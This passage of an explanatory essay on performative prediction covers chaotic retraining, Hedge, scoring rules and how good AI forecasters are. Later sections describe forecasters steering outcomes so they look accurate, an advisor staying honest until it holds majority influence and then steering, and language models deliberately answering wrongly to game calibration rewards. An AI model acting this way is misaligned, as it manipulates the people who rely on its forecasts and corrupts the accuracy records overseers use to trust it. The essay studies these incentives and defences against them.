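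The other theorem covers two features and a common learning rate. However small that rate is, the system becomes chaotic once total influence L is large enough. Chaos, as Li and Yorke define it, means that there are uncountably many starting points such that the paths from any two of them repeatedly come arbitrarily close and then separate again. The theorem doesn't show that a typical starting point leads to irregular motion, so the simulations matter too.

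To prove the theorem, Piliouras and Yu let all predictors start with the same model, so that they stay identical. If p is the weight on the first feature and p\* is its stable value, then

p' = p / (p + (1 − p) × exp(α(p − p\*)))

where α is proportional to η(1 + L). This is the map from the earlier study of drivers choosing between two roads. In the simulations, α = 20η(1 + L) and p\* = 0.7, so the slope at the steady state is 1 − 4.2η(1 + L). The table follows p from their starting value of 0.2, with L = 14.

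| Round | η = 0.01 | η = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.200 | 0.200 |
| 1 | 0.528 | 0.998 |
| 2 | 0.652 | 0.838 |
| 3 | 0.684 | 0.394 |
| 4 | 0.694 | 0.985 |
| 5 | 0.698 | 0.472 |
| 6 | 0.699 | 0.965 |
| 7 | 0.700 | 0.340 |

Piliouras and Yu ran 100 rounds and found that both the weights and the forecasting errors were chaotic at a learning rate of η = 0.05. With small enough learning rates, p settled at 0.7. The results were similar when predictors had to estimate gᵢₖ from samples of 10 or 100 observations.

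Averages can hide such instability. Each round adds α(p\* − p) to ln(p/(1 − p)), which stays bounded, so p averages p\* = 0.7 over time even in the chaotic run. *The route to chaos in routing games* proves the same for traffic. On two identical roads with heavy demand, each road carries half of the traffic on average, but nearly all drivers take one road and then nearly all take the other. Their average travel time approaches twice that of an even split.

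Identical predictors behave exactly like one predictor with their total influence, L, so the chaos in the theorem comes from total influence rather than competition. The theorem should also exclude the case where the two features are perfectly balanced (p\* = 0.5), because the study of drivers found at most a two-step cycle there.

The simulated market is also extreme, because at L = 14 the outcome moves 14 times as far as the forecasts, in the opposite direction. Even at the stable weight of 0.7, the mean squared error is about 474. It would be 1, the variance of the noise, if everyone could forecast zero, but the weights must be non-negative and sum to one, which rules this out.

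### Adding influence and moving it

In this model, total influence grows as predictors enter. Suppose each fund has an influence of 1 and η is 0.05. With eight funds, the slope at the steady state is −0.89 and the market settles. A ninth fund changes the slope to −1.10, and the steady state becomes unstable.

This applies to funds that bring new capital. Advisors who compete for the same followers instead divide a fixed total, L. If they all have the same learning rate, how they divide it does not affect the stability of the steady state in this model, because the slope that can fall below −1 depends on L and not on each advisor's share.

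A more general condition allows each predictor to affect every other one differently. In *The Reflexivity Threshold*, Mahrous and Di Pietro (2026) use a matrix whose entry in row i and column j limits how far predictor i's best model can move when predictor j's deployed model moves by one unit. The matrix's spectral radius is the long-run factor by which each application of the matrix multiplies disturbances. If the spectral radius is below 1, full retraining converges to a unique stable set of models.

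Earlier work combined all the effects into one number, which could be far too pessimistic. For example, suppose 100 predictors form a ring, and each one's best model moves by 0.9 units when its neighbour's model moves by one unit. Retraining converges because the spectral radius is 0.9, but the older condition gives 9, so it doesn't guarantee convergence.

For the travel-time forecasts in the last section, suppose service j publishes forecast θⱼ and has a share wⱼ of the drivers, and the actual time is μ + a × Σⱼ wⱼθⱼ. The shares sum to 1, so the spectral radius is |a|, and moving drivers between services doesn't affect the condition. If every service retrains fully on the latest outcome, they all publish the same forecast after one round, so the actual time no longer depends on which service each driver follows.

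Mahrous and Di Pietro show that no general guarantee is possible when the spectral radius exceeds 1. For a spectral radius of 1 + ε, they construct a noisy system in which any learning method's total losses grow in proportion to time for on the order of 1/ε rounds. Some systems with a spectral radius above 1 can still be stable.

They also keep the matrix constant and list changing matrices as an open extension. Shifting influence can destabilize predictors that would settle under each pattern of influence alone. Suppose that in odd months, service B's best forecast moves by 2 for every unit of change in A's forecast, and A's best forecast doesn't depend on either service. In even months, the roles reverse. Either matrix alone has a spectral radius of zero, so any error disappears within two rounds. But when the matrices alternate, an error of 1 in A's forecast becomes an error of 2 in B's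 and then an error of 4 in A's.

Farina and Perdomo extend their result on stable mixtures to any number of predictors and any strength of feedback, provided every predictor uses a no-regret algorithm. This result doesn't contradict the chaos theorem, because it concerns averages over many rounds and because a constant learning rate can produce high regret when feedback is strong.

### Earned influence as a learning algorithm

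The exponential rule for influence is a learning algorithm called Hedge, or multiplicative weights. In *Introduction to Online Convex Optimization* (2019), every advisor starts with a weight of 1. Each round, the algorithm picks one advisor to follow, with probability proportional to its weight, and then multiplies every advisor's weight by exp(−η × loss). If the loss is the squared error, this is the influence rule with β = η and errors summed over the whole history. Kopányi and colleagues averaged errors over only three periods, so Hedge's guarantee doesn't carry over to their markets.

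The guarantee limits total regret relative to the best single advisor. *Modifying Squint for Prediction with Expert Advice in a Changing Environment* (2022) gives Freund and Schapire's version for K advisors over T rounds. If losses lie between 0 and 1 and η = √(8 ln K / T), then

regret ≤ √((T/2) × ln K)

With 10 advisors and 1,000 rounds, η is about 0.14 and regret is at most 34, or 0.034 per round. This bound holds for every sequence of losses. No algorithm's worst-case regret can grow more slowly, according to *On the optimality of the Hedge algorithm in the stochastic regime* (2018).

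A crowd that assigns influence this way will do nearly as well as the advisor with the best record, even if the losses react to the crowd's choices. But in that case the advisors' records depend on whom people followed, and Hedge does not adjust for this.

In the earlier example, where one advisor always forecast 1 and the other always forecast 0, people who looked only at the latest error caused lock-in when βκ was above 2. Under Hedge with positive feedback, lock-in happens at every positive β, because small leads accumulate and the advisor who starts ahead eventually gets all the influence.

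The advisor that gains nearly all the influence can be the one whose forecast is less accurate when everyone follows it. Let w be advisor 1's share of the influence, and let the outcome be 0.6 + 0.8(w − 1/2). If everyone follows advisor 1, the outcome is 1 and the forecast's squared error is 0. If everyone follows advisor 2, the outcome is 0.2 and the squared error is 0.04. Suppose advisor 2 starts with 75% of the influence and Hedge then gives it nearly all of the rest. The table shows total squared errors over the next 1,000 rounds.

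| | Total squared error |
|---|---|
| Following advisor 2, as people did | 40 |
| Advisor 1's forecasts, judged on the outcomes that occurred | 640 |
| Advisor 1's forecasts, if everyone had followed them | 0 |

Ordinary regret compares the first two rows and finds that people chose well. Policy regret, which came up earlier, compares the first row with the last and equals 40. If fₜ is the loss in round t, which can depend on all choices x₁, …, xₜ so far, the two definitions are

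regret = Σₜ fₜ(x₁, …, xₜ) − min over y of Σₜ fₜ(x₁, …, xₜ₋₁, y)

policy regret = Σₜ fₜ(x₁, …, xₜ) − min over y of Σₜ fₜ(y, …, y)

Ordinary regret replaces only the latest choice, while policy regret replaces the entire history. If choices don't affect events, the two are equal. *Policy Regret in Repeated Games* (2018) gives weather forecasting as an example of this, and stock market competition as an example where ordinary regret has no natural interpretation.

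A small investor's choice barely moves the outcome, so after lock-in that investor is better off with advisor 2. Ordinary regret is therefore the right standard for each follower alone, even though policy regret is right for all of them together.

This also makes policy regret hard for a crowd to reduce. The remedy mentioned earlier, staying with one choice long enough to see its effect, works for a single decision-maker if outcomes depend only on recent choices. *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary* shows that policy regret then grows at most in proportion to T^(2/3). For a crowd, the same remedy would require most people to follow an advisor with a visibly worse record.

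### Trust that depends on past accuracy

*Performative Prediction on Games and Mechanism Design* (Góis, Mofakhami and colleagues, 2025) studies a game in which a forecast affects whether people cooperate. Each person starts with an amount B and can pay a share c of it to cooperate. If at least a fraction T of the group cooperates, everyone keeps what they have left. If not, everyone loses B with probability r. The game could represent containing a pandemic or protecting a shared resource. When c is below r, a self-interested person who knows what the others will do cooperates only if exactly one more cooperator is needed.

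A forecaster publishes each person's probability of cooperating. People also have their own expectations about their neighbours, and they divide their trust between the two. If τ is a person's trust in the forecast, the update after each round is

τ' = τ × F / (τ × F + (1 − τ) × O)

where F is the probability that the forecast gave to what the neighbours actually did, and O is the probability from the person's own expectations. This is Hedge with two advisors, η = 1, and a loss equal to minus the logarithm of the probability. For example, suppose a neighbour defects after the forecast gave a 10% chance of cooperation and the person expected 80%. Then F is 0.9, O is 0.2, and trust rises from 50% to 82%.

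Góis and colleagues first analyse people who trust the forecast completely. The forecaster keeps retraining for accuracy by predicting that everyone will repeat their last action. Suppose 7 out of 10 people must cooperate.

- If the first forecast names exactly 7 cooperators, each of them sees 6 others and cooperates. The other three see 7 and don't. The forecast comes true and the group succeeds.
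- If it names 8, nobody believes that exactly one more is needed, so nobody cooperates. The next forecast is that nobody will, and that comes true in every later round.
- If it names 6, the four people expected to defect cooperate instead. The next forecast names those four, and then nobody cooperates.

Every other number also leads to zero cooperation. If all numbers from 0 to 10 are equally likely at first, the group fails with probability 10/11. With 100 people and a threshold of 70, it fails with probability 100/101. Under the general theorem, the probability that nobody cooperates is at least 1 minus a term of order 1/N, where N is the number of people. With c = 0.2 and r = 0.4, people keep an average of 86% of B in the successful state and 60% in the failed one.

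Góis and colleagues conclude that seeking stable, accurate predictions can minimize welfare. The forecast is perfectly accurate in both the good state and the bad one, so accuracy can't be used to tell them apart, and retraining nearly always leads to the bad one. The size of the effect depends on people responding to exact numbers and cooperating only when their own choice is decisive. Many real people cooperate for other reasons or are unsure how many others will cooperate, which would make the good state easier to reach.

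The theorem fixes trust at 100%, so it leaves out earned influence. A smaller example with three people in a row and T = 2/3 includes it. Each person's group is that person and their immediate neighbours. Each end person therefore needs the middle person to cooperate, but the middle person's group can succeed with one defector. The middle person cooperates only if they think it likely enough that exactly one of the other two will. The only accurate forecast is that nobody cooperates.

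A forecaster who wants all the groups to succeed must therefore understate one end person's willingness to cooperate. In an example with c = 0.3, r = 0.5 and an 80% expectation of cooperation, the middle person's trust starts at 50%. The forecaster gives one end person a 12% probability of cooperating and the other 100%. Everyone cooperates, and the wrong forecast reduces trust to 16%, which is too low for the forecaster to bring about cooperation again. The forecaster then correctly predicts that nobody will cooperate, which surprises the middle person so much that trust rises to 82%. Three more rounds of cooperation bring it down to 21%, and the forecaster has to rebuild it. Góis and colleagues prove that such oscillation is the best strategy for some rates of discounting future success.

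They also simulated networks of 20 people whose trust could change, with neural networks as forecasters. When trained for accuracy, the forecasters produced very little cooperation unless the threshold was as low as 0.2 or 0.3. Training for welfare increased cooperation but made the forecasts less accurate. That training assumed the forecaster knew exactly how people decide, which a real forecaster would have to learn. These simulations combine a forecaster that learns, outcomes that react to its forecasts, and trust that depends on its accuracy, but the forecaster's only rival is each person's own fixed expectation.

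### How small differences can decide who relies on AI

People can also lose the ability to do without an advisor. Huang and Vishnoi (2026), in *Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation*, model someone who repeatedly does similar tasks and delegates a share p of them to an AI. Let h be the person's skill and q the AI's, both between 0 and 1. Their squared errors are (1 − h)² and (1 − q)². The two changing quantities follow

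dh/dt = h(1 − h) × [(1 − p)(1 − h) − Δph]

dp/dt = v × p(1 − p) × [(1 − h)² − (1 − q)²]

Practice raises a person's skill, while delegating to the AI erodes it, and Δ sets how strong the erosion is. The person delegates more when the AI makes smaller errors than they do, and v sets how quickly delegation increases. The second equation is a continuous-time version of Hedge, with the AI and the person's own judgement as the two advisors.

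If p is fixed, skill always approaches the same level, whatever it was at first. If p adapts, there are two stable outcomes. In one of them the person is fully skilled and delegates nothing, and in the other the person has no skill left and delegates everything. A boundary in the plane of h and p separates the starting points that lead to each. It passes through an unstable steady state at

h = q, p = (1 − q) / (1 − q + Δq)

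For example, let q = 0.5 and Δ = 2, which puts this point at h = 0.5 and p = 1/3. Two people start with the AI's level of skill. The one who starts by delegating 30% of tasks ends up working alone with full skill, while the one who starts by delegating 36% ends up relying on the AI for everything.

A better AI lowers the boundary, so at q = 0.7 the person who started at 30% also ends up fully reliant. That person's squared error settles at 0.09, whereas without AI it would have fallen to zero. Delegating can still improve performance at first, so recent results wouldn't show the long-run harm.

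In this model, the AI gains influence without forecasting any better, because using it weakens the alternative, much as lock-in makes a rival advisor look bad. The AI's skill and the right answers to the tasks are fixed, so the model has no retraining or performative outcomes. Huang and Vishnoi intend it to show what kinds of outcome are possible, not to predict how much skill real users lose.

### What the theorems cover

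Machine-learning researchers have also studied users who choose among services that learn from them. In *Emergent specialization from participation dynamics and multi-learner retraining* (2022), groups of users move between services according to a multiplicative-weights rule, while each service retrains on the users it has attracted. *Dynamics of Learning under User Choice* (2026) describes Su and Dean's proof that a related method converges, and examines how services that specialize in their own users can serve everyone else badly. In these models, a service affects who uses it but not how each user behaves.

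The table compares the main results, with the asset-market model of Brock and Hommes included for comparison.

| Result | Predictors learn | Forecasts change outcomes | Accuracy earns influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brock and Hommes: cycles and chaos | No | Yes | Yes |
| Piliouras and Yu: convergence or chaos | Yes | Yes | No |
| Mahrous and Di Pietro: convergence below a threshold | Yes | Yes | No |
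| Su and Dean: convergence | Yes | No | Yes |
| Góis and colleagues: convergence to low cooperation | Yes | Yes | No |
| Huang and Vishnoi: two long-run outcomes | Only the person | No | Yes |
| Hedge: low regret | Allowed | Allowed | Yes |
| Farina and Perdomo: stability on average | Yes | Yes | Allowed |

The last two results come closest to covering the whole loop because they hold however the world reacts, but they only limit average losses. None of these theorems shows when models, outcomes and influence stabilize together.

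We can at least calculate an example with all three. Suppose travel time is 88 − 1.2 × (average forecast), where the average weights two services' forecasts by their shares of drivers. The correct forecast is 40 minutes. A fast service publishes the latest travel time as its next forecast, while a slow one moves its forecast a quarter of the way towards that time. With fixed shares, travel times settle only if the fast service has less than about 81% of the drivers. In the table, both services first forecast 50 minutes and the fast one starts with 90% of drivers. Earned shares follow Hedge with β = 0.001 per squared minute.

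| Round | Travel time, fixed shares | Travel time, earned shares | Fast service's earned share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 28.0 | 28.0 | 90% |
| 1 | 52.4 | 52.4 | 90% |
| 2 | 25.8 | 26.2 | 84% |
| 3 | 55.2 | 52.9 | 80% |
| 4 | 23.0 | 27.7 | 69% |
| 5 | 58.4 | 48.9 | 61% |
| 6 | 19.6 | 33.1 | 52% |
| 7 | 62.2 | 44.0 | 48% |

Rewarding accuracy stabilizes traffic here. The fast service overreacts and makes larger errors, so drivers leave it, and the swings die out. This depends on drivers having a more cautious rival to switch to, and on negative feedback, which makes the service causing the swings less accurate. Under positive feedback, the same rule locked in whichever of the two fixed advisors started with a large enough lead.

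## Does rewarding accuracy encourage advisors to steer outcomes?

In the two-advisor example, the advisor that always forecast 1 became accurate only because people followed it. It would have published the same forecast if they hadn't. A steering advisor may have an identical track record, but it chooses its forecasts partly to bring about outcomes that make it look accurate. Kopányi and colleagues found no sign of manipulation among their participants, who had little to gain from it, but an advisor that earns influence or rewards through accuracy may have more reason to try.

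### When honesty gives the best score

A scoring rule turns a probability forecast and an outcome into a number. It is strictly proper if an advisor can expect the best score only by reporting the probability it believes. A common example is the Brier score, the squared error when an event counts as 1 and its absence as 0. If the forecast is p and the true probability is q, the expected error is

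q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The first term measures misreporting, and the second measures how unpredictable the event is. If the forecast has no effect on q, the advisor can change only the first term, so it scores best by reporting honestly.

Suppose an advisor forecasts the chance that a crowdfunding campaign will reach its target, and potential backers read the forecast. If the advisor forecasts 70%, the actual chance is also 70%. Each percentage point the forecast is above or below 70% moves the actual chance by a quarter of a point in the same direction.

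| Forecast | Actual chance | Misreporting | Unpredictability | Expected error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 70% | 0 | 0.2100 | 0.2100 |
| 80% | 72.5% | 0.0056 | 0.1994 | 0.2050 |
| 90% | 75% | 0.0225 | 0.1875 | 0.2100 |
| 100% | 77.5% | 0.0506 | 0.1744 | 0.2250 |

The advisor does best by forecasting 80%, although it knows that the chance will then be 72.5%. If the actual chance moves by α points for each point of the forecast, and α is below 1/2, the best forecast p differs from the actual chance by α × (p − 1/2), unless p reaches 0% or 100%. The advisor therefore exaggerates away from 50%, as the optimal model for the video platform did. Exaggerating reduces the expected error by only about 2% here, so an advisor would need many similar forecasts to discover this strategy by trial and error.

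### How far the best-scoring forecast can be from the truth

Other scoring rules have the same problem. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) proves that for every strictly proper rule, people could react so that the only self-consistent forecast is not the best-scoring one. Such reactions are also typical. If the reaction is a smooth curve drawn at random from a broad class, there is zero probability that any forecast strictly between the extremes is both self-consistent and best-scoring.

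Steering can do more damage when several forecasts are self-consistent. In an example by Oesterheld and colleagues, a newspaper's AI forecasts a bank run with probability p, and the actual probability becomes

p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9)

If the newspaper publishes a forecast of 10%, 60% or 90%, the probability of a run matches the forecast. If its first forecast is below 60% and it repeatedly retrains the AI on the results, the forecast settles at 10%. But an AI that minimizes its expected Brier score forecasts a run with 100% probability. A run then happens with probability 94.6%, which gives the AI an expected score of 0.054, lower than the 0.09 it would get from the honest forecast of 10%.

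For yes-or-no questions, a different scoring rule can reduce the misreporting. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that if α has a known upper limit, some proper rule keeps the best-scoring forecast as close to the actual probability as the designer wants. Their rule is impractical because its scores grow exponentially with the forecast. To keep the error below one percentage point when α is 0.25, such a rule must penalize a small misreport about 270,000 times as heavily at 75% as at 25%. They prove that any rule with a similarly tight guarantee has the same defect. When there are several self-consistent forecasts, their rule still favours either the highest or the lowest.

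With three or more outcomes, for any given limit on influence, there is some error that no proper scoring rule can prevent, even an impractical one. When influence is small, this error shrinks only in proportion to the influence.

To estimate how large the errors might be, Oesterheld and colleagues simulated 948 random linear reactions to forecasts with five possible outcomes, using a rule equivalent to the Brier score. The best-scoring forecast was an average distance of 0.100 from the actual probabilities and 0.152 from the self-consistent forecast. A distance of 0.1 is roughly equivalent to overstating one outcome's probability by seven percentage points and understating another's by seven. But influence was strong in these simulations. Their fitted trend lines imply that, on average, a change in the forecast could move the actual probabilities by up to about 0.56 times as much. Advisors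 with less influence would usually have less reason to misreport.

The theorems and simulations assume an advisor that knows how people will react to its forecasts and uses this knowledge. Ordinary retraining doesn't use it and can settle at a self-consistent forecast, as in the travel-time example. Oesterheld and colleagues show that no-regret learning also makes the prediction error vanish on average. In a prediction market, prices come close to self-consistent forecasts if each trader is small relative to the market.

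Policy regret suits a crowd choosing which advisor to follow, but it is a risky target for training an advisor. Because it includes how the world reacts to forecasts, an advisor trained to minimize its own forecasting error by this standard would learn to steer outcomes.

### Forecasts for each possible action

*Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2025) uses the example of an intensive care unit that gives extra care to patients whose predicted risk of death is above 70%. For one type of patient, the risk is 90% without extra care and 20% with it. The best-scoring single forecast is exactly 70%, which is too low to trigger extra care. With that forecast, 90% of these patients die, but the expected Brier error is only 0.13. A forecast just above 70% would save most of them but have an expected error of 0.41. One way to remove the forecast's effect on the outcome is to ask what would happen under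 each action that people might take in response.

Suppose the hospital asks the advisor to forecast the risk both with and without extra care. An honest advisor reports 20% and 90%, the hospital provides the care, and the expected error is 0.16. But the advisor can lower its expected error by claiming that extra care would raise the risk to 95%. The hospital then withholds the care, so nobody finds out that this forecast was false, and the honest forecast of 90% has an expected error of only 0.09. Hudson cites a 2010 proof by Othman and Sandholm that no scoring rule that treats all outcomes alike can solve this problem with a single advisor if the decision maker always takes the action that looks best.

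Hudson's solution is to have at least two advisors compete. Each receives its own score minus the average score of the others, so these differences always sum to zero. Steering the hospital towards a more predictable action no longer helps an advisor, because it improves the rivals' scores just as much. For each action, the hospital uses the most favourable forecast it receives.

If both advisors falsely claim that extra care leads to a 95% risk, each has a relative score of zero. One of them can do better by reporting the true risk of 20%. The hospital then provides the care, and the honest advisor wins by 0.56 because its expected error is 0.16 and the other's is 0.72. Similarly, if both advisors falsely claim that patients do well without extra care, one of them can win by correcting its own forecast without changing the hospital's decision.

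Hudson proves that in every equilibrium, where no advisor can gain by changing only its own forecasts, the decision maker takes the best action and the forecasts for that action are honest. Among scoring rules that treat all outcomes alike, only this zero-sum form can achieve this for every set of preferences. The main theorem assumes that all advisors know the true probabilities and that the decision maker sticks to the rule even when forecasts conflict. The actions must also be specific enough that advisors cannot influence how they are carried out. For example, if a diner asks only about restaurants, an advisor can still influence the choice of dish. Advisors may also collude if they share an interest outside the competition, such as a common owner, because colluding cannot lower their combined score, which is always zero.

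Hudson tested the method on small neural networks that forecast eight possible outcomes for each of eight actions. The training deliberately rewarded steering by adjusting the networks according to how their forecasts affected the decision as well as how accurate they were. Without competition, the networks became very accurate about the actions taken, but their accuracy across all actions rose and then fell sharply, and the decision maker's results stopped improving. With zero-sum training, accuracy across all actions and the decision maker's results both kept improving. Zero-sum training also reduced steering in networks that had already learned it, and did so faster than removing the reward for steering when the two competing forecasts differed slightly. The method can therefore work in a synthetic environment, even when advisors disagree somewhat about the probabilities.

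In *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*, Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025) use a causal model to show that a correct conditional forecast always exists if the forecast affects the outcome only through the action and no hidden factor affects both the action and the outcome. Suppose a government imposes social distancing whenever the forecast chance of many Covid-19 cases is above 50%, and distancing always prevents them. No unconditional forecast can be correct, but the conditional forecast "many cases without distancing, few with it" is correct.

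A correct forecast may exist but not score best. Boeken and colleagues describe a forecaster who finds traffic on one route hard to predict and falsely announces a terrible jam there. Drivers take the other route, where the forecast is accurate, so nobody tests the false forecast. Boeken and colleagues prove that ordinary scoring rules can't, in general, elicit correct forecasts when the forecast influences the action, and they propose two remedies that need only one forecaster.

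The first approach is to reward the advisor according to how well the decision turns out, plus a small bonus for accuracy. The decision maker must be able to measure what it wants, and must know the smallest difference between the results of different actions so that it can keep the bonus from outweighing that difference. The second approach is to estimate how unpredictable the outcomes were and subtract this from the advisor's error. In the crowdfunding example, only the misreporting column would then count, and 70% would be the best forecast. For the Brier score, the estimate requires at least two observed outcomes for each action. The second approach also gives the advisor no reason to prefer one self-consistent forecast over another, so in the bank example 90% would score as well as 10%.

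Conditional forecasts work better for a hospital choosing between two treatments than for a market. An asset's price depends on what thousands of investors do, so an advisor would have to forecast the price at every possible level of demand. Boeken and colleagues acknowledge that it may be hard to justify the assumption that a forecast affects the outcome only through the decision it informs.

### What competition for future influence adds

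Competing for influence can give advisors a reason to misreport their beliefs even when forecasts don't affect outcomes. *No-Regret and Incentive-Compatible Online Learning* (Freeman, Pennock and colleagues, 2020) shows this for a close relative of the exponential rule. The same thing happens under the exponential rule itself when β = 5 and only the latest error counts. Suppose an advisor believes an event has a 50% chance, while two rivals report 0%.

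| Advisor's report | Share if the event happens | Share if it doesn't | Expected share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 95.5% | 12.5% | 54.0% |
| 35% | 90.0% | 21.3% | 55.6% |

If the event happens, the rivals are so wrong that the advisor gets most of the influence whichever report it gives. The advisor therefore gains by moving its report towards theirs, in case the event doesn't happen.

Freeman and colleagues restore honesty by multiplying each advisor's share by

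1 − η × (its loss − the influence-weighted average loss)

where η controls the speed of adjustment. An advisor's next share is then a straight-line function of its own loss, so a proper score again rewards honesty. This rule has low regret too, but its guarantee of honesty covers only advisors who care about their influence in the next round.

*No-Regret Incentive-Compatible Online Learning under Exact Truthfulness with Non-Myopic Experts* (Komiyama, Mehta and Mortazavi, 2025) extends the guarantee to influence in any future round. For each past round, its method picks one advisor at random and may give it a penalty point. The probability of a point is 1/2 plus a quarter of that advisor's loss in that round. The method follows the advisor with the fewest points, and redraws all the points before the next round. Honesty maximizes an advisor's chance of being followed in every later round.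 But the proof assumes the advisors' beliefs are fixed in advance and independent across rounds, so it doesn't cover advisors that can change future outcomes.

With feedback, future influence adds a further incentive. An outcome that becomes easier for everyone to predict earns nobody extra influence under the exponential rule. An advisor gains from outcomes that match its own forecast and contradict its rivals'. In the two-advisor example with κ = 1, an advisor with share w led its rival by 2w − 1 in squared error. If their forecasts are D apart instead of 1, the lead becomes

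(2w − 1)D²

If an advisor has 60% of the influence, a disagreement of 1 with its rival gives it a lead of 0.2, and a disagreement of 3 gives it a lead of 1.8. An advisor with a majority can therefore gain influence faster by making its forecasts more extreme, and its rival can protect itself only by copying those forecasts. An advisor with less than half of the influence loses influence by disagreeing.

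So an advisor that values future influence has a reason to forecast honestly until it has a majority and to steer after that. The forecaster in Góis et al. similarly rebuilt trust to use it later. The argument comes from a simple model and assumes that the advisor plans ahead and understands the feedback. If the argument holds, a good record from when an advisor had little influence is weak evidence of how it will behave with more.

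### Have AI systems learned to steer?

Hudson lists several reasons an AI system might learn to steer without anyone intending it. A model might search for the forecast with the best expected score. It might also learn from historical data to pursue accuracy, then do so partly by steering once it can affect outcomes. Developers might also use a training method other than gradient descent, or select models by their results.

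Selection has produced steering in simple experiments. In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020), models predicted two numbers that varied randomly around zero, so the honest prediction for both was zero. Predicting more than 0.5 for one number stopped the other from varying in the next round. This raised the expected squared error in the current round by at least 0.25, but removed the other number's variance from the error in the next round. A model that weights both rounds equally can therefore lower its total expected error this way if that variance is above 0.25.

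Models trained by ordinary gradient descent did not learn to steer outcomes, because each adjustment depended only on the current error. Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, which runs many models in parallel and regularly replaces the worst 20% with copies of the best 20%. It ranked models by their last prediction in each interval, so a model ranked higher if its earlier predictions had made the last one easier. Models then often learned to steer. People who move influence to the advisor with the best record also select by results, so they could favour advisors that steer, even if none plans to.

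Rotating the models through separate copies of the environment prevented steering in this test, because any change one model caused then benefited a different model. But rotation didn't work well in a simulated news recommender, where population-based training had made users' interests drift earlier and faster.

The closest observation in language models involves a model that predicts whether its own answer is correct, and so has some control over the outcome it predicts. When developers reward a model only for stating its confidence accurately, it can get a perfect Brier score by giving an answer it knows is wrong and stating zero confidence. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) proves that adding one point for a correct answer removes this incentive. If the answer is correct with probability p, the expected reward for honest confidence is p − p(1 − p) = p², so an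 answer that is more likely to be correct always has a higher expected reward. In an experiment on a question-answering dataset, the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy was 0.03 with this reward, compared with 0.37 with a reward for correctness alone. Accuracy was almost the same, at 62.1% and 63.0% respectively.

The logarithmic score, another strictly proper rule, doesn't work in the same way because its penalties have no limit. With one point for a correct answer, the expected reward is

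p + p ln p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p)

which is negative when p is below about 65%. A deliberately wrong answer with almost no confidence earns close to zero, so on such questions it beats an honest attempt. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*, found that language models do learn this. On practical datasets, models trained with rewards that left such an incentive sometimes answered selected questions wrongly to make their confidence accurate, while rewards designed to remove the incentive resisted the problem.

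## How far do AI forecasters in use meet the conditions for instability?

Language models can learn to game an accuracy score, but that alone doesn't create a loop between accuracy and influence. People also have to find AI forecasts good enough to follow, their actions have to move the outcome, and influence has to shift towards whichever advisor was recently most accurate.

Stability also depends on how similar the advisors' errors are, and similarity can increase or reduce it. In the two-advisor example, switching between advisors who nearly agreed could not cause instability. But if every advisor extrapolates price rises strongly enough, a market is unstable no matter which advisors have influence.

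### Are AI forecasts good enough to follow?

The best AI systems now forecast politics, economics and other world events about as well as top human forecasters. The forecasting website Metaculus regularly compares a team of AI bots with a team of ten professionals. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that the professionals beat the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, down from 20 points in the second quarter of 2025. If the teams were equally good, chance would produce a gap of at least 0.26 points about 94% of the time. The best individual humans still seem to have a small lead, since four of the ten professionals ranked above every bot.

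ForecastBench is a benchmark that compares AI systems with superforecasters, people with exceptional records in forecasting tournaments. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The test of equal accuracy gave p = 0.41 for the leading system, from the company Cassi AI. The institute's *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* had extrapolated to parity slightly later, in November 2026.

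Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the human forecasts date from 2024, while the AI systems compared with them keep improving. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in the result, but the institute acknowledges the same weakness. The Metaculus comparison avoids this problem because both teams forecast in the same season.

An investor needs a forecast that beats the market price, which may be harder than matching a superforecaster. On some questions, ForecastBench gives its entrants the current price from a prediction market, so an AI can score well by copying it. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) examined the results of 527 forecasters in August. Among those with enough resolved questions, 442 did worse than the price they had received, and none did significantly better after a correction for the number of tests. A Cassi system and the superforecasters'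 median forecast came closest. The correction is strict, so it could miss a small real advantage.

Some traders report far better results. Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, met the founder of an AI forecasting company who claimed to have turned $35 into $2 million in seven months on the prediction market Kalshi. Another founder claimed to be beating the stock market by 25%. Alexander believes them but gives no trading records. Traders who lost money also have less reason to talk about it, so these anecdotes don't show what a typical follower of AI forecasts would earn.

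The cost of a forecast matters as well as its accuracy. Alexander paid $8 for an AI forecast that took five minutes, whereas a team of human superforecasters might charge tens of thousands of dollars and need weeks. In the goods-market model, instability required the good forecast to cost more, so it becomes less likely if AI makes good forecasts cheap. Biased advisors could still cause cycles in an asset market.

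### Does following a forecast change the outcome?

A bot that predicts an economic statistic for ForecastBench doesn't change the statistic, because nobody acts on the forecast. Schmitt's theorem implies that high scores on such a benchmark can't show how accurate the bot would be if people did act on its forecasts. *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* (Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues, 2026) argues that AI systems change their surroundings once others respond to them. Its opening examples, such as competing reservation bots that leave fully booked restaurants half empty, are hypothetical.

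How far AI forecasters meet the conditions for instability depends on where people use their forecasts. The table compares three settings. Its last row is a judgement based on how each setting works, not on measurements of how quickly people change advisors.

| | Thin prediction market | Large stock market | Route guidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feedback | Positive for the price, usually none for the event | Positive | Negative |
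| Size of influence | A few thousand dollars can move a price | Small for most single advisors, larger for many who agree | Grows with the share of drivers who follow the same forecast |
| Speed of reallocation | Fast if software chooses whom to follow | Fast for automated funds, slow for many savers | Probably slow, because drivers see little of rival apps' accuracy |

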